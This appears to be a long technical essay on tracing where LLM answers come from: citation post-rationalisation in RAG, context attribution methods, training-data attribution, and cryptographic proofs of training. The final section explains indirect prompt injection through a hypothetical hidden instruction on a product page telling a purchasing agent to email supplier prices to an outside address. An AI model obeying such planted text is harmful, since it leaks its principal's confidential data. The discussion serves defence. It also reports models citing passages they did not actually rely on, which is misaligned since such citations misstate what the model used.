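In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that seems to fit. They tested Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents. After it had answered a question with citations, they copied a few words of a cited statement to the end of another document and asked again. The model now cited that document in 57% of cases when it had previously considered the document relevant but not cited it, compared with 12% when the document was random.

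In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and checked how often it would have cited the same document without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still available.

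The planted words moved the citation for 9.1% to 14.8% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on web text. Looser scoring raised the rate to only 17.8% on the dataset both teams used, so it explains little of the gap from 57%. The models and prompts also differed, so neither figure is a general rate for AI citations. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and found no detectable improvement.

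A citation that moves this easily is poor evidence of where an answer came from. But Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite that summary. They didn't check by hand how often this explained the change in citation.

### Training a model to cite its tools

Yu, Jia and colleagues (*TRACER*, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to attach a record to every sentence it writes. The record identifies the tool call and the evidence behind the sentence, and whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from that evidence. For training and testing, they built TRACE-BENCH, which has 14,183 image questions that require tools such as text recognition and web search, and kept 2,550 of them for the final test.

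| Measure on the test questions | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.23% |
| Traceability: the cited call and evidence exist and support the sentence | 93.61% |
| Provenance F1: agreement with the reference records, penalising both missing and extra ones | 90.52% |

The same model, trained on tool use without these records, answered 70.94% correctly and made 4,949 tool calls, while TRACER made 3,486. The records therefore seem to help the model choose its tools and help people check its work.

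They still don't show what caused an answer. While building the benchmark, Yu and colleagues removed each cited piece of evidence and discarded the record if nothing changed. This tested the training examples, not the finished model's answers. Another language model also judged whether the evidence supported each sentence. Yu and colleagues write that their checks do "not prove that the model internally used the evidence causally".

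### Removing one page at a time

A direct test of whether a page affected the answer is to remove the page and measure how the probability of the original answer changes. The model can compute the new probability from the original answer's text, without generating another answer.

```
influence of page i = log p(answer | all pages) − log p(answer | all pages except i)
```

Researchers use logarithms because the probability of a long answer is the product of many token probabilities, which makes it tiny. To test one claim, they measure the probability of only the words in that claim.

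This requires the probability of a chosen text, which anyone can compute for an open model but many commercial services don't provide. Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that output text alone can't reliably show whether an answer was grounded. In their tests of four model families, a measure based on token probabilities separated correct from fabricated answers better than any combination of text features. They also describe an industry trend towards disclosing less.

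Without probabilities, an investigator can remove one document at a time, generate a new answer, and compare its wording with the original. Faizan and Alharthi did this in ProvenAI. Their influence score gives 80% of the weight to changes in the answer's words and 20% to changes in its citations. The test takes 11 runs per question with ten documents, so they turned it off for the full set of 7,405 questions from the HotpotQA benchmark. The 71.55% citation score for that set is based only on comparing document titles.

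The worked example, in which one cited document seemed to have little influence, is weaker than it looks because that document scored low only in comparison with the others. The ten documents averaged 0.97 out of a possible 1, so even the lowest must have scored at least 0.65. Comparing text can also miss a fall in probability that is too small to change the answer.

The pump buyer could estimate the probability by running the request many times with and without a page and counting how often the model recommends Alder. With 50 runs of each version, a measured fall from 90% to 55% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Reliably detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 700 runs of each version.

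### When two pages state the same fact

Suppose Alder's product page and the trade magazine both state that only Alder's pump can handle the pressure the company needs. The probability that the model recommends Alder depends on which pages it receives:

| Pages supplied | Probability of recommending Alder |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 |
| Product page only | 0.9 |
| Magazine only | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.2 |

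Removing either page alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so each page has zero influence by this test, even though removing both lowers the probability by 0.7.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides that 0.7 between the pages. Each page's share is the average amount it adds to the probability across every order in which the pages could be supplied. The product page raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 if it is supplied first and adds nothing if it is supplied second. Its share is the average of 0.7 and 0, which is 0.35, and the magazine's share is the same.

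The general formula for source *i* is:

```
φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
```

Here *n* is the number of sources, *S* is each possible set of sources that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the probability of the answer when the model sees only that set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the sources in *S* arrive before *i*. With two pages, *S* is either empty or contains the other page, and each case has a fraction of one half:

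```
φ = ½ × (0.9 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.9) = 0.35
```

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Zero is how much less likely the recommendation would have been if this page alone had been missing. The Shapley value of 0.35 is this page's share of the pages' combined effect.

If the pressure claim turned out to be false, Alder could point to the zero and argue that its page made no difference, because the magazine had printed the same claim. The magazine could make the same argument about Alder's page. The company should therefore also remove both pages together to see how much the claim itself affected the answer.

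A page's share also depends on how many others repeat it. If a third page stated the same fact, each would get about 0.23, although any one of them alone would still raise the probability to 0.9. A page with a low Shapley value may therefore still be able to produce the answer alone.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of sources. That means 4 combinations for two sources, 1,024 for ten and over a billion for thirty.

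### ContextCite: learning from random removals

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, tests a small random sample of combinations and fits a simple model to the results.

1. Split the supplied material into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make 32 versions of it, removing each source from each version with a probability of one half.
3. Compute the probability *p* of the original answer for every version.
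4. Find the weights that best predict those probabilities:

```
ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w_1 × v_1 + w_2 × v_2 + … + w_d × v_d
```

Here *v_i* is 1 if the version includes source *i* and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is a constant, and the weight *w_i* is the source's score. The left side converts a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value, as a sum of weights can.

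The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, which works well here because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The number of versions needed grows slowly with the length of the text, but in proportion to the number of sources that matter.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models, using questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that required several documents, and news summaries. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's probability fell. The sentences ContextCite found were generally more influential than those found by methods based on similar wording or on the model's internal signals. ContextCite also did better than Kernel SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, especially with few removals.

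The researchers estimate that the method takes 32 times as much computation as generating the answer. The 32 runs can happen in parallel, and the investigator can reuse them to score any other statement in the same answer.

ContextCite adds up separate effects, so it can't accurately represent two pages when either one alone is enough. Fitting its formula to all four rows of the pump example, without LASSO, gives each page a weight of 1.79. The fitted model predicts a probability of 0.38 with neither page and 0.79 with one page, but the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9. An investigator can detect such errors by keeping a few random removals out of the fit and checking how well the weights predict the resulting probabilities.

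### Using attention to reduce the cost

As a language model produces each token, it computes attention weights, which control how much it draws on each earlier token. These weights require no extra computation, but they don't always show how much each token influenced the answer. In the ContextCite tests, average attention worked almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

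A model has many attention heads, each with its own attention weights, and some heads' weights show more reliably than others' which supplied material changed the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that learns how much to rely on each head. It removes random parts of many training examples, measures the effects, and finds the combination of heads that best predicts them. To score a new answer, it only has to combine that answer's attention weights. AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many removals for every answer, with a fraction of the computation. It can also estimate which parts of a model's written reasoning led to its final answer.

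Other methods target very long inputs. TracLLM searches for the relevant passages and then reduces the noise in their scores, while AttnTrace combines attention measurements from random samples of the input. All the attention methods need access to the model's internals, so a customer of a closed model can't use them on the model that wrote the answer.

### Sources that shaped an earlier step

Suppose the purchasing agent reads Alder's page, writes a summary, and bases its recommendation on the summary 20 steps later. If an investigator removes the page but leaves the summary, the answer may hardly change. The investigator can suspect this problem when the agent's own notes score high and everything it read scores low.

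Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) trace such an answer backwards in *Tokengeist*. Their software scores every earlier message for its influence on the answer and keeps up to three. If one of these is the agent's own message, the software likewise scores the messages before it. If one is a tool result, the software goes to the message that requested it, then looks for what prompted the request. It continues until it reaches the user's messages or standing instructions, or has gone back eight steps.

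In one customer service conversation, an agent told a traveller that insurance would cover a full refund. Scoring all the messages in a single pass pointed to a notice that the booking had been cancelled, which had nothing to do with insurance. Tracing backwards led to the traveller's health problem and the insurance entry in the booking.

On a set of airline and retail conversations, a single round of scoring found 18% of the original sources on average with the two best scoring methods, while tracing backwards found 87%. The links between messages were less reliable, especially for answers that combined several sources.

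GPT-4.1, a closed model, generated the conversations, while open models did the scoring. A customer can therefore apply the method to any stored transcript, but the result shows where an open model finds the relevant information, not what the closed model used. Language models also produced the reference annotations, and Tang and colleagues say their scores measure agreement with those annotations, not with the model's internal workings.

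A more direct test would be to remove Alder's page at the step where the agent first read it, then let the agent redo every later step. This takes much more computation, and the agent might read different pages the second time.

| Method | Access needed | Cost of checking one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a page and compare the text | The full request and the ability to run it again | At least one new answer per page |
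| Remove a page and compare probabilities | The probability of a chosen text | One run per page |
| ContextCite | The probability of a chosen text | Usually 32 runs |
| AT2 | Attention weights, plus training once for each model | Very little if the weights were saved |
| Tokengeist | The transcript and, for its best results, an open model | One run for each message it traces |

### When to distrust a score

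Scores based on random removals can change from one attempt to the next. If a second set of removals gives different pages the highest scores, the investigator needs more removals before drawing any conclusion.

Removing text can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. Removing whole paragraphs or pages avoids many of these changes in meaning, but shows less precisely which text affected the answer.

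If the answer stays just as likely after the investigator removes every page, the model probably relied on its training or on the question itself. In that case, a score near zero would be correct even for a page that fully supports the answer.

### What a provider could attest

A provider could sign a record of an attribution test, or run the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that signs the record. The record would contain hashes of the model's weights, the full context, the answer and the scoring program. It would also show how the program divided the material into sources, which removals it made and what scores it calculated. A zero-knowledge proof could establish the same facts, but for ContextCite it would have to cover 32 runs of the model.

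This evidence would show that a stated procedure ran on a stated model and context, but the score would still be an estimate that depends on the procedure. In the example with two pages, a provider could truthfully attest that each page had zero influence, or that each had 0.35. It could also try several procedures and publish only the result that suited it. The company should therefore agree on the procedure with the provider before anyone sees the scores.

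Attesting what happened inside the model is much harder. In *Towards Computational Provenance*, Belay (2026) built tiny models that could reach the same answer to an arithmetic problem by two internal routes. Trusted software recorded the route and authenticated the record with a secret key. The route then determined slight preferences between synonyms in the output text, and a detector used those preferences to identify the route. This worked for all 128 pairs of runs in each test.

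However, Belay had designed these models so that every calculation passed through a known internal state. The larger one had only 546,088 parameters. When Belay trained similar models to produce only the answer, the search for a comparable state in one of them failed.

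## Tracing an answer to training data

If the purchasing agent still recommends Alder Pumps after the company removes every page from the prompt, the company might suspect something in the model's training data, such as an old forum post that praised Alder. Training data attribution means estimating which training examples changed an answer.

People who ask whether the post was responsible may be asking whether the training data contains text that matches the answer, whether the model would have answered differently if its developer had left the post out, or whether the developer trained the model on the data it says it used. Anyone who has the data can search it for a match in seconds. Answering the second question requires retraining the model without the post, or estimating what retraining would do. Checking the developer's account of its data requires evidence from the training run itself.

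### Searching for matching text

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models. The data for the largest OLMo 2 model contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of it for word-for-word matches with an answer.

The search uses a sorted index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. For the text "pumps need oil pumps leak", the index is:

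```
leak
need oil pumps leak
oil pumps leak
pumps leak
pumps need oil pumps leak
```

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other, so a computer can find them like words in a dictionary, by repeatedly halving the part left to search. Searching 4.6 trillion positions takes only about 43 halvings. The same lookup finds partial matches. A search for "pumps need water" would end just after the last line, and comparing the phrase with that line shows that the longest match is "pumps need".

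OLMoTrace processes an answer as follows.

1. Starting from each token of the answer, it finds the longest passage that appears in the training data. It drops passages that run past the end of a sentence, start or end partway through a word, or lie inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the most unusual passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To measure this, it multiplies together how common each token is, so long passages with rare words come first.
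3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping passages and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

Search and retrieval took 4.46 seconds on average for answers of about 458 tokens. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool highlighted the words and showed training documents containing them, often with a link to the original web page. A user can then judge whether the source is reliable. But many matches are only loosely relevant. GPT-4o rated the top document's relevance at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

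Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that a matching document caused the answer, or even supports it. A model may have learned a common phrase from thousands of other documents, or put the same words together itself. Exact matching also misses reworded sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, which break exact matches. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked.

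Any provider could run such a search on its own training data, but customers of closed models can't. The pump buyer would have to ask Anthropic to search Claude Fable 5's data for Alder, then trust that the search covered all of it. A negative result could still be useful, because if Alder's name appears nowhere in the data, under any spelling, the forum post can't be the explanation.

### Deriving the influence estimate

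The direct way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for each of 3.2 billion documents would take 3.2 billion training runs. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result from the finished model instead. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) sets out the derivation.

Training looks for the weights *θ* that minimise the average loss *L*, a measure of how badly the model predicts each of the *n* training examples. Now give one example, *z*, a little extra weight *ε*:

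```
θ(ε) minimises  (1/n) × Σ L(θ, z_i) + ε × L(θ, z)
```

When *ε* is zero, this is ordinary training and gives the finished model's weights, *θ\**. When *ε* is −1/*n*, the extra term cancels the example's share of the average, which is the same as removing the example from the training data.

At a minimum, the gradient ∇ (the slope of the loss in every direction) is zero:

```
(1/n) × Σ ∇L(θ(ε), z_i) + ε × ∇L(θ(ε), z) = 0
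```

Differentiating this with respect to *ε*, at *ε* = 0, shows how fast the weights move as the example's weight changes. The Hessian *H* is the curvature of the average loss, meaning how quickly the gradient itself changes:

```
H × dθ/dε + ∇L(θ*, z) = 0
dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)
```

Multiplying this rate by −1/*n* gives the estimated effect of removing the example:

```
θ without z ≈ θ* + (1/n) × H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)
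```

For example, a model might have a single weight, *θ*, which it always outputs. Its training data is the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. If its loss on each example *z* is ½(*θ* − *z*)², its total loss is lowest when *θ* is the mean, 4.

```
gradient for the example 10:   4 − 10 = −6
curvature H:                   1
estimated change:              (1/4) × (1/1) × (−6) = −1.5
estimated output without 10:   4 − 1.5 = 2.5
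retrained output without 10:   (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2
```

The estimate has the right direction but is only three quarters of the true change, because it keeps the curvature at 1. Removing the 10 lowers the curvature to 0.75, and dividing −1.5 by 0.75 gives the correct change, −2. In this model the estimate is always (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true change, so with a million examples the error would be one part in a million.

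To trace an answer, an investigator needs the effect on the answer instead of the effect on the weights. One more multiplication gives the change in the answer's loss:

```
influence of z on the answer ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)
```

A positive score means removing the example would make the answer less likely. Examples score highly when training on them pushes the weights in the same direction as training on the answer would.

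The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train neural networks that far, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the usual mathematical fixes change the score so that it no longer estimates the effect of removing an example. Even a perfect estimate for one document can miss the effect of a group. If fifty forum posts praise Alder, removing any one of them may change nothing, as in the earlier example of two pages that state the same fact.

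### Fitting the estimate to a language model

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, so every practical method replaces it with something smaller.

Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to do this at the scale of large language models. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the model separately and builds its curvature from two small tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its output. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature has a trillion entries, while the two tables have two million in total.

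The method also needs a gradient for every training example, and each gradient is as large as the model. These gradients are too big to store, so the method must recompute them for each new batch of questions. Grosse and colleagues therefore studied only a small number of questions and searched only a small part of the training data.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) reduces this computation with TrackStar, which compresses each gradient once and reuses the result for every later question.

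1. Compute the gradient for a training passage, then divide each part by its typical size, so that a few large numbers don't dominate.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves how similar two gradients are.
3. Correct for curvature by reducing the directions that many gradients share. This includes directions common to a whole set of questions, such as those that come from the questions' wording.
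4. Scale every gradient to the same length, so that a long passage doesn't win merely because its gradient is large.
5. Compare the passage's compressed gradient with the answer's by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products.

The researchers applied this to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training data, about 160 billion tokens. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes.

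### Why similar text may have little influence

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with two ordinary search methods, BM25 (which matches words) and Gecko (which matches meaning). For each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, they checked whether each method's top ten passages included one that stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the answer rose.

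| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Ordinary search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

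A model may have learned a well-known fact early in training, so later passages that repeat it change the model little. Models also guess from partial information. When asked where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. This suggests that the model guessed from the name. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said only that the writer was born in Amsterdam. TrackStar also made plain errors, such as returning a podcast listing for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

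The extra training step is only a rough test of influence, because it measures what a passage would add at the end of training, not what the model would have lost without it. A passage that taught the model a fact early on could therefore score near zero. The test also favours TrackStar, because TrackStar relies on gradients from the same final point in training.

In the pump buyer's case, a forum post that names Alder is therefore an obvious possible source but not necessarily the main influence on the answer. Hundreds of pages that mention Alder alongside words like "reliable" might matter more, although none of them recommends the company.

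### Testing the estimates by retraining

The strongest test of a tracing method is to remove some training data, retrain the model and see whether the method predicted the result. In the usual version, called the linear datamodeling score, researchers make many copies of the training set, each missing a different random selection of examples. They train a model on each copy, measure its loss on a test question, and compare the order of those losses with the order the method predicted. A score of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means the predictions are no better than chance.

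The score depends only on the order of the predictions, not their size. If a method predicts losses of 2.1, 2.4 and 2.2 for three models and the true losses are 2.0, 2.9 and 2.3, it gets a perfect score. Because the test removes random groups of documents, a method can score well and still be wrong about which of two particular documents mattered more.

By this measure, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) came close to solving the problem for small training runs. The method records the run, then goes backwards through it step by step, calculating how each example's weight affected the final result. This gives the exact rate of change that other influence methods approximate, without assuming that training reached a minimum.

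| Model and training | Score for MAGIC | Score for earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained to classify images | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions | 0.97 | No better than chance |

These scores are for removing a random 1% of the data. They fall when more is removed, because MAGIC still extrapolates in a straight line, as in the example with four numbers.

MAGIC also gives the pump buyer a more useful result than most methods, because the buyer wants to know about one particular model. Training twice on the same data usually produces two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Earlier methods predict what would happen on average across such runs. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights and the order, so their result applies to a single model.

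However, tracing each answer takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That is practical for a small fine-tuning run but not for fully training a model like Fable 5. The method also requires small changes to the training data to have steady, predictable effects, which they don't in many standard training processes. One workaround is to treat the first few hundred training steps as fixed, but then the method can't measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

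### Where the estimates fail

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a different retraining test on models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and trained a second model on the rest. If only the original model got a question right, the removed sentences presumably accounted for the difference. The researchers then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set.

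| What the researchers removed | Example | Best result for any influence method |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities after "there" | "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" | At most 51% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | At most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a general collection of texts | "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" | 35% |
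| Facts, in Wikipedia | The same kind | 26% |

These results are better than an investigator should expect, because the researchers ranked sentences by how much more they supported the right answer than a matching wrong one, which requires knowing the right answer. For reflexive pronouns, BM25, a plain word search, scored 100% and easily beat the influence methods.

A sentence from outside the removed set isn't always a mistake. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". When one method was tested on facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

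The Wikipedia model correctly answered questions on about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data covered well. After the researchers removed the sentences that linked each pair of names, along with many that mentioned only one, the retrained model still got about 400 of them right. It may have guessed some from the list of possible answers, and the filter may have missed some sentences. Still, if removing every obvious source often leaves an answer unchanged, a single source will rarely determine the answer.

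In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such failures. They taught a model invented facts, for example that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so they knew exactly which documents it had learned each fact from. TRAK, an influence method, found about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but fewer than 10% when 50 did. The share EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the question reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

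Part of the problem is that the evidence in a document is often only a few tokens long, and averaging over the whole document hides it. The standard loss makes this worse because it shrinks the gradient of any token the model already predicts confidently:

```
standard gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient
```

*p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If *p* is 99% for the token that states the fact, that token keeps only 1% of its weight. Yu and colleagues used the log-odds gradient instead and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents mixed in, these two changes raised the share of right documents found by a simple gradient method from 1% to 100%. On an outside set of real facts, the log-odds change alone improved results in retraining tests by up to 4.9 times. The first test used invented facts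 that were unusually easy to separate, so its perfect result doesn't mean the method would work as well on a model's full training data.

No method has become the standard. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark covering data selection, toxic text filtering and fact tracing, found that no method was best at every task and that simple methods were sometimes good enough. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) proposes training one copy of the model towards the answer and another away from it, then ranking training examples by how differently the two copies predict them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted data.

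Influence scores for a large model are a good way to find training documents worth investigating, but they are weak evidence that any one document caused the answer.

### Proving which data the developer used

All of these methods depend on the investigator having the real training data. A dishonest developer could remove the forum post before handing the data over.

A dataset commitment makes that harder. Before training, the developer publishes the root of a Merkle tree of all its documents, like the one for the company's supplier files. With 3.2 billion documents, the developer would need 32 hashes to prove that one belongs to the collection. If it sorted the tree, it could also prove that the forum post is missing, but this would not rule out a near-identical copy.

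The root doesn't connect those documents to the model, so the developer could still train on a different collection or add unlisted documents.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof-of-training-data as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. The developer supplies the data, the training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier can then repeat the training between some of the checkpoints and check whether this produces roughly the same weights.

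Two further checks make cheating harder. The developer commits to the random seed in advance, which limits its freedom to search for a training run that matches its claims. Models also briefly retain recent training examples unusually well, so if the developer says it used certain documents just before a checkpoint, the verifier can test whether the model saved there predicts those documents better than it otherwise should.

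The verifier has to see the data, so a developer that wants to keep it secret would need an auditor it trusts. Checking a sample is better at catching large deceptions than small ones. If the verifier repeats a random 1% of the training, it has only a 1% chance of repeating the part where the developer secretly added one document.

Zero-knowledge proofs could keep the data secret. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to prove the steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains small additions to them. The proof covers the model's predictions, the gradients and each update to the weights, and the researchers applied it to models with up to 13 billion parameters. It doesn't cover the original training, which gives the model most of its knowledge.

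### What ZKPROV guarantees

In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) try to avoid the computation needed to prove every training step. Their example is a hospital that wants answers to come only from a model trained on approved patient records. A trusted authority, such as the hospital, approves the data, and a provider that may be dishonest trains and runs the model.

1. The authority puts the data set into a hash tree and signs a description of it, which includes the root.
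2. The provider fine-tunes a base model on the data. It commits to the signed description and to the difference between the new weights and the old ones.
3. For each layer, the provider generates a list of challenge numbers, multiplies them by the weight differences and adds up the results. Namazi and colleagues call the total a binding value.
4. When a user asks a question, the provider returns an answer with a hash that covers the question, the answer and the commitment to the data set's description.
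5. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the authority's signature is valid, that the binding values and weight differences are correct, and that the hash matches.

The steps in the paper's algorithms do not fully prove its claim that the answer came from a model trained on the approved data.

Suppose a layer has two weights, fine-tuning changed them by 0.2 and −0.1, and the challenge numbers are 3 and 5. The binding value is 3 × 0.2 + 5 × (−0.1) = 0.1. If the provider had secretly trained on other data, the changes might be 0.4 and 0.3, with a binding value of 2.7. The provider could prove this arithmetic correct just as easily. The challenge numbers come from random values that the provider chose, not from the contents of the data set, so the check would still pass.

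The proof also doesn't cover the model run that produced the answer. A provider could write the answer by hand, or get it from another model, and include it in the hash. Under the paper's formal definition, a provider commits forgery only if it gets a proof accepted for a data set description that the authority never signed.

| Claim | Does a valid proof establish it? |
|---|---|
| The authority signed this description of a data set | Yes |
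| The committed weight differences match the base and new weights | Yes |
| The provider tied this question and answer to that description | Yes |
| Training on the data set produced the new weights | No |
| The new weights produced the answer | No |
| The data set influenced the answer | No |

Namazi and colleagues suggest closing two of these gaps in future work by adding existing proofs of training and of inference. Even then, the proof wouldn't cover the base model's earlier training, so the hospital couldn't tell whether an answer came from its records or from that earlier training.

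The researchers tested ZKPROV on a MacBook Air, using Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on 800 medical questions. They report that producing a proof took 0.84 seconds for 8 layers and 1.45 seconds for 32, and that checking it took 0.43 and 1.06 seconds. But in their comparison with other systems, they list 122 seconds for producing a proof and 1.5 seconds for checking it, and they don't explain the difference. They also report the same times for one, two and three data sets as for 8, 16 and 32 layers, although these are supposed to be separate tests. Because of these discrepancies, it is uncertain how long ZKPROV takes to produce and check a proof.

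### Proving that one document mattered most

To verify the claim that a particular document influenced an answer most, an outsider would need three connected pieces of evidence, and proof that the model in question wrote the answer.

| Evidence needed | Closest tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data: the developer can't change the list of documents later | A dataset commitment | Whether the list is complete |
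| A verified training run: this data, and nothing else, produced these weights | Proof-of-training-data; zkLoRA for fine-tuning | The full training of a large model, if the data must stay secret |
| A verified influence calculation: this document scored highest under a stated method | MAGIC, for small training runs | Proof that someone ran the calculation correctly on the fixed data |

All three have to refer to the same data and the same weights. Otherwise a developer could prove an honest training run for one model and calculate influence for another. None of the tools in the table connects all three. The combination Namazi and colleagues propose would link the data, the weights and the answer, but it does not calculate influence.

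MAGIC would be a natural candidate for the missing part because it already works through the whole training run. However, its calculation takes three to five times as much computing as training, and proving the result would take far more. If a proof multiplied the computing by 41 to 50, as Solberg's system does for inference, tracing one answer would take as much computing as 120 to 250 training runs.

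As with scores for supplied pages, people can manipulate the result by picking whichever method supports their claim. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) acknowledges this risk.

For a small model, an auditor could repeat the work instead of relying on a proof. Suppose the pump buyer fine-tunes an open model on its own purchasing records. The buyer could publish a commitment to the records, fix the random seed and the order of the examples, and use software that gives identical results on the same hardware. An auditor with the records could then repeat the training, confirm that the weights match and run MAGIC on the recommendation. This would show which purchasing record had the most influence, but not whether the open model favoured Alder before fine-tuning.

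For Fable 5, the company depends on Anthropic. It could ask Anthropic to search the training data for Alder's name, and ask for an independent auditor to confirm that the search covered all the data. The search would show whether the data included the forum post, but not whether the post changed the recommendation.

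## Using provenance to defend against hidden instructions

Suppose Alder's product page contains a sentence in white text on a white background that tells any AI agent reading it to email an outside address the prices the company pays its current suppliers. An employee who opened the page would see an ordinary pump listing. The purchasing agent reads the page's full text, and it has an email tool and access to the supplier files.

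This is indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads. The proofs of origin described so far would all pass. The notary's record would show that the page came from Alder's server, and the provider's signature would show that the model requested the email. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that signatures address provenance but not intent. A proof of origin can show who published the page, but not whether its instructions are safe to follow.

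The attack works because the model receives the employee's request and the web page as one stream of tokens. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares it with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Engineers solved that problem by setting the structure of the command before adding the user's text, so the database couldn't run the text as a command. Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from other text, so this fix doesn't work inside a model. But the software around the model can usually track where each piece of text came from and use that information to defend against the attack.

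### Valid signatures on a bad purchase

Hidden instructions are already a problem for shopping agents, which read product descriptions that merchants write. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed statements, called mandates, to record what the customer asked for, what the cart contains and how to pay. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, mandates can also serve as evidence in a dispute. But no mandate records why the agent chose a product.

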